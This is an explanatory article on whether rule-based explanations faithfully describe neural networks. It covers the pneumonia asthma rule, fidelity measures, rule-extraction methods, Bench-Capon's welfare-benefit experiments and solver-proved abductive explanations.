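# Faithful and plausible rules: what rule-based explanations say about how neural networks behave

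## What makes a rule faithful to a network, and what makes it plausible to a person

A rule-based explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves, using if-then statements or some other explicit procedure. People want such explanations of neural networks because a trained network is a large collection of numbers that nobody can read like a checklist. Attempts to explain what networks do go back to the late 1980s, according to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018). Readers can find a rule absurd even if it describes the network correctly, or sensible even if it doesn't. A 1990s study of pneumonia patients illustrates this difference.

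### The asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held the outcome and 46 findings from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The team used 9,847 records as a training set, the examples from which a learning method builds its model, and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

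One of the eight models was a neural network. It consisted of small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a smooth curve $s$. Leaving out constant terms, the network computed

$$h_j = s\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad y = s\Big(\sum_j v_j\,h_j\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the patient's findings, the $h_j$ are eight units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and $y$ is the estimated risk of death, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and $v$ little by little so that $y$ comes closer to the recorded outcomes. The finished network had about 600 weights, and a doctor could learn very little by looking at them.

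Another model was a list of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that learned it, which searched the training set for findings associated with survival or death. One rule predicted high risk if the systolic blood pressure was below 60, and another predicted low risk if the patient was under 23 and had a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. The model combined the votes of all the rules that applied, rather than stopping at the first, and gave more weight to rules that had done well on the training set. It classed a patient whom no rule covered as high risk. The lists had 90 to 427 rules each, but a person could read every rule.

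One of the rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Neither of the two 1990s papers prints it. It became famous through later accounts by Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, above all *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The rule reflected a real pattern in the records, though it looked like a mistake because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The 46 findings included nothing about treatment, so a learning program could link the lower death rate only to asthma.

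*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) is a little more tentative about the cause. It reports that the project's doctors thought the asthmatics had probably received intensive care, and that the doctors added that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The explanation is convincing, but it is the doctors' judgement, and none of the accounts gives a count of how hospitals actually treated these patients.

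The team decided not to use the neural network on patients, although it considered neural networks its most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues give the scores as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted findings, scored 0.77. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching scores for models that were tested on 2,287 other patients and predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths.

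That gap probably overstates what the team gave up. The logistic regression in the 2005 study scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of how it selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, which is not a statistically significant difference. On the 14,199 patients in the earlier study, the network outscored logistic regression by only about 0.02.

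The team rejected the network because the asthma rule suggested that it might have learned other patterns like it. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. A model that rates asthmatics as low risk might recommend sending them home without the treatment that kept them alive. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find the other patterns. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also survive more often because they receive more aggressive care. So the team used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

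Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found some basis for this worry when they fitted a readable model to the same 14,199 patients. Their additive model computes a separate risk score for each finding (and for a few pairs of findings) and adds up the scores. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and reproduced the asthma pattern. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed.

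The asthma rule was learned from the patient records, and nobody extracted it from the neural network. Caruana says the team was "pretty sure" the network had learned it too. The team could have checked this directly with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, they could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and compared the network's two risk predictions. The published accounts report no such check.

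The team's assumption is still reasonable, since three quite different methods all found the pattern. But models that are trained on the same records and perform about equally well can differ a lot on individual patients. Cooper and colleagues showed this in 1997 with five of their models, including the network. They used each model to select the roughly 40% of patients with the lowest predicted risk of death. Of the patients who died, 53 were selected by at least one model, including 21 selected by only one and 7 selected by all five.

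### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what a model does, or how the model does it. Plausibility is how readily a person accepts the explanation as a good reason for the output. Researchers assess faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Assessing plausibility requires asking people, so researchers run experiments on what people find convincing.

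The additive model illustrates the four combinations well because we can read its scores for asthma and cancer directly. It lowers the predicted risk for asthma and raises it for cancer.

| | Plausible to a doctor | Implausible to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the additive model** | "Cancer raises the predicted risk" | "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" |
| **Unfaithful to the additive model** | "Asthma raises the predicted risk" | "Cancer lowers the predicted risk" |

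For the neural network of the 1990s, nobody knows which row the asthma statements belong in.

The worst explanation in the table is "asthma raises the predicted risk", because a doctor would find it plausible and approve a model that does the opposite. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is much more useful because it sounds wrong. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, make the general point that a conflict between an extracted rule and expert knowledge can be a sign of trouble in the model. An explanation method that adjusted its rules until experts liked them would remove that sign. Ras and colleagues likewise distinguish understanding how a network reached an output from agreeing with the output.

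Plausibility also depends on the reader and what they know. Once the doctors had thought about intensive care, the asthma rule made sense to them as a fact about hospital records, but it was still a very bad reason to send a patient home.

This points to a weakness in the rule that is separate from its faithfulness to any model. The rule rests on a dataset regularity, a pattern that holds in one dataset because of how someone collected or built it and that may fail elsewhere. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana describes such patterns as "statistically true in the data" but wrong for the model's intended use. Whether the regularity does harm depends on that use. An insurer forecasting deaths under current hospital practice should keep the asthma pattern, as Caruana notes, because it improves the forecasts. A hospital deciding whom to admit would be changing the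 practice that produced the pattern. Finding this problem requires knowing where the data came from, because comparing the rule with the model cannot reveal it, even if the two match exactly.

### How closely a rule can match a network

Claims of faithfulness differ in strength. The weakest is that the rule and the network give the same output on a sample of inputs. A stronger claim is that they agree on every possible input, and the strongest is that the rule also describes the computation inside the network.

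Researchers measure agreement on a sample as fidelity. For a rule $R$, a network $f$ and a stated set of $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[R(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. The correct answers appear nowhere in the formula. They matter for accuracy, the share of inputs on which an output matches the correct label.

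Suppose a network and a rule each sort ten patients into high and low risk. The network is wrong about Ann and Bob, and the rule is wrong about Carol and Dan. Both have an accuracy of 8/10, but they agree on only the other six patients, so the rule's fidelity to the network is 6/10. A completely faithful rule would reproduce the network's mistakes about Ann and Bob, with a fidelity of 10/10 and the same accuracy of 8/10.

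A rule that is more accurate than the network cannot be fully faithful to it. With two possible outputs, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree, so the share of disagreements is at least as large as the difference in accuracy. This helps in interpreting *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), which evolves sets of rules to imitate a network's outputs. The researchers trained networks on breast cancer cases whose measurements all lay in the middle 80% of the range, then tested the networks and rules on the extreme cases as well.

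On held-out cases from the middle range, the networks were right every time and the rules had an accuracy of 0.947, so their fidelity was also 0.947. On the extreme cases, the networks' accuracy fell to 0.759 while the rules scored 0.909, so the rules must have disagreed with the networks on at least 15% of those cases. Kodavanti and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a strength, and it is one in a diagnostic tool, but a reader who used the rules to predict what the networks would do with unusual patients would be wrong at least that often.

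Fidelity is also an average, so it can be high even when a rule list is wrong about the network for every member of a small group. For example, a network might rate all 30 asthma patients among 1,000 patients as low risk, while a rule list rates them as high risk but matches the network on the other 970. The rule list's fidelity would be 0.97, even though it would misdescribe the network for the patients whose ratings matter most.

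If a rule agrees with the network on every possible input, such surprises cannot occur, but testing cannot establish that agreement. Even if each of the 46 findings could take only two values, there would be $2^{46}$ possible patients, or about 70 trillion, and the test set has only 4,352. For some networks, a mathematical proof can establish agreement on all the inputs in a stated range.

Even a rule that agrees perfectly with a network's outputs may not show how the network computes them. Each of the pneumonia records had an entry for asthma and a count of how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, the patient had. One network might use the asthma entry. Another might ignore it and get the same information by subtracting the other nine diseases from the count. As long as the counts are correct, the two networks have identical outputs, and the rule "asthma lowers the predicted risk"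 is true of both.

Suppose the hospital blanks out the asthma entry to fix the problem. This fixes the network that reads the entry but not the one that uses the disease count. Caruana warns that removing variables such as asthma from the data does not solve the problem, and the second network is an example of how removal could fail. Anyone who wants to repair a network, or predict how it will respond to changed inputs, may need a rule that is true of its internal computation.

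### Two ways to extract rules

Unlike the pneumonia rule learner, some methods derive their rules from the network. Most of these are classed as either "pedagogical" or "decompositional" in the literature.

Pedagogical methods feed inputs to a network, record its outputs and learn rules from the resulting pairs, without looking inside the network. TREPAN, from 1995, is the best-known early example, and it arranges its rules as a decision tree. Vilone and Longo describe a similar method, REFNE, which first replaces the correct labels in the training set with the network's outputs. It then generates new inputs by choosing random values for each feature, labels them using the network and adds them to the set. Next it looks for a single feature value that always goes with the same output. For example, if the network labels every patient with some finding as high risk, that becomes a rule. When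 single features yield no more rules, REFNE tries pairs and then triples. It stops at three conditions because its designers thought that people cannot follow longer rules.

Vilone and Longo ran REFNE, TREPAN and three other pedagogical methods on networks for 15 datasets, and no method was consistently better than the others on their eight measures.

The choice of queries affects how closely the rules match the network. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved their breast cancer rules from random inputs instead of real cases, agreement with the networks on the middle-range cases fell from 0.947 to 0.927. Random inputs include many combinations that no patient has, and the rules have to match the network's output on those too.

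Decompositional methods translate a network into rules layer by layer. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) explains how an earlier method, DeepRED, works. DeepRED starts at the output and learns rules that predict it from the last hidden layer, for example "if unit 3 is above 0.5 and unit 7 is below 0.2, then high risk". It then replaces each condition with rules about the layer before, and continues until only the original inputs remain. If a rule has three conditions and each has four possible replacements, that one rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. The same thing happens again at the next layer, so the running time grows exponentially.

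Their own method, ECLAIRE, avoids the multiplication by translating the whole if-part of a rule at once. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output from the values of that layer's units. For each of these rules, it checks whether the whole if-part is true on each training example, then learns new rules that predict this from the inputs. It combines the rules from all the layers into one set and predicts by vote. When ECLAIRE uses a common tree-learning program to learn the rules, its running time grows at most in proportion to $dN^3m$, for $d$ hidden layers, $N$ training examples and up to $m$ units in a layer. This is slow for large $N$ but far better than exponential growth.

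ECLAIRE uses a network's hidden layers to find better rules, but those rules don't describe the network's internal computation. The final rules mention only inputs and outputs, and they reach a verdict by pooling votes from every layer, whereas the network passes values from each layer to the next. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore evaluate the match by fidelity on test data, which shows only how well the rules agree with the network on that sample.

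### Rules for one decision and rules for the whole model

A global set of extracted rules is meant to predict the network's output for any input, while a local rule explains a single output and holds for that input and others close to it. The method Anchors produces local rules by searching for features that are enough to determine a classifier's prediction. In Vilone and Longo's example, the phrase "not bad" can be enough for a classifier to label a text as positive.

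Ras and colleagues state that local explanations are more faithful than global ones. This makes sense, since a local rule has to match the network on far fewer inputs. But a reader may apply it too broadly. A rule that correctly explains why a network rated one 40-year-old asthmatic as low risk might fail for an 80-year-old with the same history.

Local rules can also miss a problem. The asthma pattern affected only patients with asthma, so a doctor who asked for explanations of other patients' individual scores might never have seen it. The pneumonia team found it because someone read the list of rules that the rule learner had produced for all patients.

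## A network trained on a welfare rule that was already known

The pneumonia team could not tell what its network had learned besides the asthma rule, and nobody had a complete, correct rule for comparison. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this difficulty by writing a rule and generating the data from it. He wanted to know whether a neural network could classify legal cases correctly, and whether it would do so for reasons a lawyer could accept.

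His rule governs an invented benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The applicant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The applicant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
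6. The applicant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions depend on twelve inputs, including five for contributions and two each for age and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant inputs to see whether they would interfere with what the networks learned.

He generated 2,400 applicants for training, half of whom qualified. To make the other 1,200, he generated 200 who failed each condition and filled in their other details at random, so most of them failed several conditions. He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, and tested them on 2,000 new applicants generated in the same way. The networks' accuracies were 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, which he thought might be acceptable even in a legal application.

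### Changing one condition at a time

Bench-Capon then made male and female test applicants with ages from 0 to 100, in steps of five. They all met every condition other than the one on age, which only some of them met. A network that had learned the rule would switch from refusal to approval at 60 for women and 65 for men.

The networks with one and two hidden layers approved these applicants at almost any age, including children. The network with three hidden layers did respond to age, but it approved people who were far too young and set the age limits for men and women 15 years apart instead of 5. Its rule was still the best of the three, even though it was the least accurate network.

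The distance condition came out worse. All three networks approved applicants at every distance, whether the patient was an in-patient or an out-patient.

### How a network can skip conditions and still score 99%

A simpler, hypothetical benefit requires the applicant to be the patient's spouse, live in the country and live near the hospital. A network checks the first two conditions and ignores distance. The test set has 600 applicants who qualify and 600 who don't. Of those who don't, 588 fail the spouse or country condition (many of them also live too far away) and 12 fail only on distance. The network wrongly approves those 12 and is right about the other 1,188, so its accuracy is 99%.

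Now suppose the 600 unsuccessful applicants each fail exactly one condition, 200 per condition. The network approves the 200 who live too far away, and its accuracy drops to 1,000 out of 1,200, or 83%. If everyone in the test meets the spouse and country conditions, and half live too far away, the same network approves everyone and scores 50%.

Bench-Capon did a similar calculation for his own data, assuming that random details meet any given condition half the time. Take a network that checks four of the six conditions and assumes that the other two hold. Only the 400 applicants designed to fail one of those two can fool it, and only if they happen to meet all four conditions that it checks:

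$$400 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 25$$

That is 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 99%, which is close to what his networks achieved.

He checked this explanation with applicants who failed exactly one condition, and the accuracies fell to between 72% and 77%. His explanation predicts 83%, because a network that checked four of the six conditions perfectly would approve everyone who qualified and reject four-sixths of the rest. The networks must have been weak on some of those four conditions too.

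*Responsible AI*, Rijsbosch's 2021 bachelor's thesis from Groningen, confirms this with a separate test for each condition. The retrained one-layer network had an ordinary accuracy of 98.6% but had not fully learned any of the six conditions. It scored about 85% on the spouse and absence conditions, 79% on capital, 77% on contributions, 59% on age and 51% on distance.

### Changing the training cases

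Bench-Capon tried to repair the rule by training new networks on unsuccessful applicants who each failed exactly one condition. A network then had to use distance to correctly classify an applicant who failed only the distance condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two scored about 98% on single-failure applicants.

Their rules were better but still wrong. The network whose responses he plotted now had the correct five-year gap between men and women, but it approved women from about 45 and men from about 50, both fifteen years too early. It also approved spouses of both in-patients and out-patients at 40 miles, where only spouses of in-patients should qualify. The one-layer network's accuracy on the original kind of test was 99.25% before and after this change, so that test could not detect the improvement.

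*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software, added much larger training sets, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table gives the accuracies (in %) of the one-layer networks; the deeper ones did about as well.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
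| 2,400, often failing several conditions | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400, failing one condition at most | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000, often failing several conditions | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000, failing one condition at most | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Training on 2,400 well-chosen cases gave better results on the three tests that probe the rule than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary cases do little to teach a network the age and distance conditions, because random details meet the other four conditions only about 1.4% of the time with the value ranges that Steging and colleagues used. A network could therefore ignore age and distance and still score 99.8%, the same as the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases.

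Networks this small can learn the two conditions when the rule contains nothing else. Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to age and distance and removed every other input, and the networks then scored about 98% or more on both conditions, even with ordinary training cases. The irrelevant inputs are only part of the problem in the full version. When Rijsbosch removed all 52 of them, the single-failure score rose only to about 85%.

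*The XAI paradox* (Steging, Schomaker and Verheij, 2019) reports a much larger gap in an earlier experiment with networks trained on pairs of abstract yes-or-no conditions. For one pair, average accuracy was 99.65% overall but below 15% on a test of one condition. The second figure is hard to believe, because half the cases in that test meet both conditions. A network that is 99.65% accurate overall gets nearly all such cases right, so it should score at least about 50% on the test. The welfare results don't have this problem and are much better evidence.

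Steging, Renooij and Verheij also used a real law, the Dutch rules on when a person must repair damage. They expressed it as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, so there are only 1,024 possible cases. After training on a sample drawn from all of these, the networks with one and two hidden layers gave the correct answer in every case.

Networks trained on only 500 cases scored about 97% to 98% on the full 1,024, but they did badly on "imputability", the condition that the person is answerable for the act. The researchers tested this with 128 cases in which only imputability could fail, and it failed in 16. They write that the networks wrongly found a duty to repair in 87.5% of cases where imputability failed. Their accuracy figures imply a lower share, between about 45% and 70%, which is still a serious gap.

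### What an auditor needs to see

Suppose an auditor asks what rule Bench-Capon's first one-layer network follows. Faithfulness here concerns only the network's outputs, so a faithful answer would be roughly "approve the patient's spouse if they are in the UK, have little capital and have paid their contributions, at any age and any distance". The auditor needs to see that this rule differs from the law, because an office that used this network would pay the benefit to 30-year-olds.

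The law itself would be a more plausible answer, since every official would recognise it. Its fidelity as a description of the network would be 99.25%, the same as the network's accuracy, because Bench-Capon's labels follow the law exactly. On applicants who fail only one condition, that fidelity drops to 72.25%. An auditor who saw only the 99.25% would conclude that the network applies all six conditions.

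Explanations that rank inputs by importance can mislead in a similar way. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) applied two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, to the welfare networks. Both score each input by how far it pushed the output towards approval or refusal.

For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, the SHAP scores correctly suggested a problem, with distance scoring no higher than the irrelevant inputs and patient type missing from the top 20. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, both inputs scored high, so the scores gave no sign of a problem, even though the network got only 64% on the distance test. It was using the right inputs but combining them wrongly, and a ranking of inputs cannot show how a network combines them.

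Rijsbosch found the same thing with a simplified version of the Dutch childcare benefit. The one-layer network scored 98.6% on ordinary cases but only 63% on the condition about nationality and residence permits. SHAP showed that the network used every relevant input, so someone who didn't know the conditions well could easily have approved it.

### When nobody has written the rule down

Bench-Capon points out that he could find the missing conditions only because he had written them himself. People often turn to neural networks because nobody can state the rule. They also can't tell whether their data resemble his first training set or his second.

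Accuracy is a better guide if most real failures involve a single condition. Bench-Capon thought this might well be true of real claims, since people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply. Steging and colleagues consider the sets with several failures more realistic. Neither paper resolves the question with data on real claims.

For many public decisions, though, a written rule exists. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encodes California's rules for food benefits and uses them to check the explanations agencies gave in real cases.

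Experts can also write down a rule that is spread across different parts of the law. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) used an expert-made model of the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, with 32 yes-or-no factors grouped under five issues. The researchers generated cases from the model, tested each issue separately and retrained the networks on cases in which at most one issue failed. The score on the worst-learned issue rose from 93.1 to 98.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Retraining helped most when there were few training cases. It still generally helped when the researchers flipped a moderate share of the factors at random, but the advantage disappeared when they flipped around 40%.

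An auditor can make a useful intervention knowing only part of the rule. For example, an auditor who knows that the benefit is only for pensioners can change the age on an approved application to 30 and check whether the network still approves it.

Experts may also find it easier to explain individual mistakes than to state a full rule. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project that used such explanations with the welfare data. Instead of a neural network, the project used a program that learns explicit rules. After an expert explained six cases that the program had got wrong, it learned a very accurate set of rules in which only a distance threshold was slightly off.

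Changing the training cases is harder without an expert. For text, one approach uses a model to pick out the passages that matter, then alters them to make new training examples. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on an earlier argument that the benefit depends on how often the model picks the wrong passages.

The labels in real decisions may also be wrong. Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen (2008), in *Argument Based Moderation of Benefit Assessment*, report very high error rates in routine benefit decisions in the Netherlands, the United States and the UK. A network that reproduced such decisions perfectly would also reproduce the officials' mistakes, and only a comparison with the law could reveal them.

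All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right condition to vary. A network that passes every test may still fail on new inputs, as some networks trained on strings of brackets do.

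## Rules proved to fix a classifier's decision

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones. For small networks, a program can prove that a rule is sufficient, meaning that its conditions on some input features fix the network's output whatever values the other features take. Such a rule is faithful to the network's outputs, though not necessarily to its internal computation.

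Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to find a sufficient rule for a single decision. Suppose a network $f$ gives the output $k$ for an input with the values $v_1, \dots, v_n$. An abductive explanation of that output is a set $S$ of positions such that

$$\forall x \in F:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow f(x) = k$$

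where $F$ contains every possible input, and where removing any position from $S$ would make the statement false. In other words, every input that shares these values gets the same output, and none of the values is superfluous.

For example, suppose a network has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes when $2a + b + c$ is at least 2. For the input (1,1,1) it outputs yes, and there are two abductive explanations. One is "a = 1", since $2a$ is already 2. The other is "b = 1 and c = 1", since $b + c$ is then 2. The rule "a = 1 and b = 1" also guarantees a yes, but it isn't minimal because "a = 1" is enough.

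Both explanations are true, and they share no inputs. Someone who saw only "b = 1 and c = 1" might conclude that the network ignores $a$, even though $a$ has the largest weight. This mistake would matter a lot if $a$ were an input the network should not use.

### Removing conditions one at a time

The method starts with the whole input as the rule, here "a = 1 and b = 1 and c = 1", and tries to remove each condition in turn. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints) looks for an input that meets the remaining conditions but gets a different output. The method removes the condition if no such input exists and keeps it otherwise.

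| Condition to remove | Remaining conditions | Input with output no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | b = 1, c = 1 | none | remove |
| b = 1 | c = 1 | (0,0,1) | keep |
| c = 1 | b = 1 | (0,1,0) | keep |

This gives "b = 1 and c = 1". If the method tries $c$ first, then $b$, then $a$, it gives "a = 1" instead.

The order of removal also matters for images. Ignatiev and colleagues explained how small networks distinguish two handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. When they removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. They accept that this explanation is logically correct but gives a person no sensible hint about the decision. Removing the outer pixels first kept the middle of the image, which looks more reasonable. They suggest trying several orders to find an explanation that is easier to interpret. Every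 explanation found this way is true of the network, but choosing the most plausible one can still hide an input that the network uses, as in the example with $a$.

The method needs one query to the solver per input, but it guarantees only that the rule has no unnecessary conditions. Finding the shortest rule is much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues gave their program half an hour per dataset to find the shortest rule for every record, and it failed on three of twelve datasets.

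### Turning a network into constraints

The solver needs the network as a list of constraints. Many modern networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. For a unit with the weighted sum $t$ and the output $y$, Ignatiev and colleagues use an existing encoding:

$$t = y - s, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad s \ge 0, \qquad z \in \{0,1\}$$

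$$z = 0 \Rightarrow s \le 0, \qquad z = 1 \Rightarrow y \le 0$$

If $z$ is 0, then $s$ must be 0 and the output $y$ equals $t$. If $z$ is 1, then $y$ must be 0 and $s$ equals the absolute value of the negative sum.

The example network can consist of one such unit with the sum $t = 2a + b + c - 1$ and a final step that outputs yes when $y$ is at least 1. To check whether "a = 1" can be dropped from the rule, the program adds the constraints $b = 1$, $c = 1$ and $y < 1$. The sum is then $2a + 1$, so $y$ is at least 1, which contradicts $y < 1$. This proves that no counterexample exists and that "b = 1 and c = 1" is enough to guarantee a yes.

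A network has one switch for every ReLU unit, so a network with 20 of them has up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of switch settings. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but larger networks are difficult because the maximum number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On tables with 9 to 32 features, the faster type of solver found an explanation in less than a second on average. The explanations included about 60% of the features on average, and all of them for some records. For the digits, finding an explanation took 53 seconds, and it included about 64% of the pixels, or 500 conditions, too many for a person to use as a rule.

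Some explanations were much shorter. For one member of the US Congress whom the networks classified as a Republican, three to five of the 16 recorded votes were enough to explain the decision, depending on which of four separately trained networks made it. An earlier method had needed nine votes to explain a different type of classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks might generalise better, but a short rule is weak evidence for that. Bench-Capon's first networks, for example, would have had shorter rules than the law because they ignored the distance to the hospital.

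### Leaving out inputs that cannot occur

Proved rules can be long because the solver considers every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a date in two different months. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, add what is known about the inputs as a constraint $\kappa$ and require only that

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow \big[\kappa(x) \Rightarrow f(x) = k\big]$$

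for every $x$. Inputs that break the constraint no longer count as counterexamples. Gorji and Rubin prove that every rule found without the constraint contains, or equals, a rule found with it. This is because conditions that fix the output on all inputs also fix it on a smaller set of inputs, and some of them may now be unnecessary.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are equal in every record the example network was trained on, and someone adds $a = b$ as a constraint. The method can then reduce the explanation of (1,1,1) to "b = 1", because $b = 1$ implies $a = 1$, and $a = 1$ is enough for a yes. This rule is proved under the constraint, but it fails for the input (0,1,0), where $a$ and $b$ differ. The sum $2a + b + c$ is then only 1, and the network outputs no.

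Whether this is a problem depends on why $a$ and $b$ are equal. If they are two ways of recording the same fact, (0,1,0) can't occur and the short rule is an improvement. If they are equal only because of how someone collected the data, the rule can fail on other data. In both cases the proof is valid under Gorji and Rubin's explicit assumption that inputs outside the constraint are impossible.

The short rule can also mislead someone who wants to change the output. The network outputs yes for (1,1,0), and "b = 1" is a proved explanation of this under the constraint. But changing only $b$ gives (1,0,0), and the output is still yes.

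A provable rule can even mislead about the direction of a feature's effect. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that outputs yes when at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1. For the input (1,1,0), the only abductive explanation is "a = 1 and b = 1". With the added constraint that $a$ and $b$ are both 1 whenever $c$ is 0, the rule "if c = 0, then yes" becomes provable, even though the classifier counts $c = 1$ towards a yes.

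Something similar could happen with a network that predicts risk for pneumonia patients. The network might raise the predicted risk for asthma but lower it by more for intensive care. If all the asthmatics in the records received intensive care, and someone added this as a constraint, "asthma means low risk" could be a proved rule about the network even though asthma itself raises the predicted risk.

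Constraints that do hold can also produce strange rules. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise finished games of noughts and crosses that X had won. For a board on which X had filled the top row, one of the proved rules didn't mention X. It required a nought in the bottom right corner and empty squares in the centre, the middle of the right side and the middle of the bottom row. Every line through that corner contains one of the empty squares, so O would need three other noughts to win and has at most two. The game isn't a draw because the board isn't full, so X must have won. The rule is true, but most people would find three crosses in a row a much better reason.

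### Constraints learned from data

Gorji and Rubin wrote their constraints by hand, but Yu and colleagues wrote a program that finds them by searching the training data for rules about the inputs that have no exceptions in that data. In US census data, for example, everyone recorded as a husband is also recorded as married. The program found about 2,000 such rules per dataset.

The rules made explanations shorter. Yu and colleagues tested them on several types of model, including binarized neural networks, whose weights can only be +1 or −1. These networks had three hidden layers with up to 64 units each. With the rules, the shortest explanations fell from an average of 7.5 conditions to 3.0 on the census data, and from 7.0 to 4.0 on data about reoffending. Averaged over all the datasets, an explanation took about 0.15 seconds to compute with the rules and 0.2 seconds without them.

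An average rule was right about 99% of the time on records that the program had not seen. But if 2,000 rules each fail for 1% of new people, the average new person breaks 20 of them, although the failures may be concentrated in a few unusual people. Yu and colleagues recommend testing the rules on separate data and removing the inaccurate ones. They also provide a method that lists the rules a particular explanation relied on, so a reader has only a few assumptions to check.

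An example in their paper shows why checking matters. From a sample of six people, one can infer the rule that every man recorded as "not in family" is separated. A small model predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Among everyone else, it predicts a low income for men who aren't husbands. When the inferred rule is used as a constraint, the explanation of one man's low predicted income shrinks to "male and not in family". But a married man who lives apart from his family also fits that description, and the model predicts a high income for him.

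A good argument for using constraints anyway is that counterexamples can be unrealistic. Yu and colleagues checked the local rules that Anchors produced for binarized networks. Only about 7% of the rules were sufficient when every combination of values counted, but 70% were sufficient under the learned constraints. The 70% figure is fairer if the constraints hold wherever the network will be used, but too high if they don't.

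Constraints on the solver can mislead someone looking for a missing condition. If a benefit office's records contain only pensioners and the solver receives this as a constraint, age drops out of every explanation, whether or not the network checks it. Without the constraint, age stays in the explanation of an approval if the network would refuse younger people.

### Complete rule lists

Abductive explanations cover one decision at a time. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) translates a whole network into a list of rules that gives the same output on every possible input. The method works for networks with two outputs and categorical inputs.

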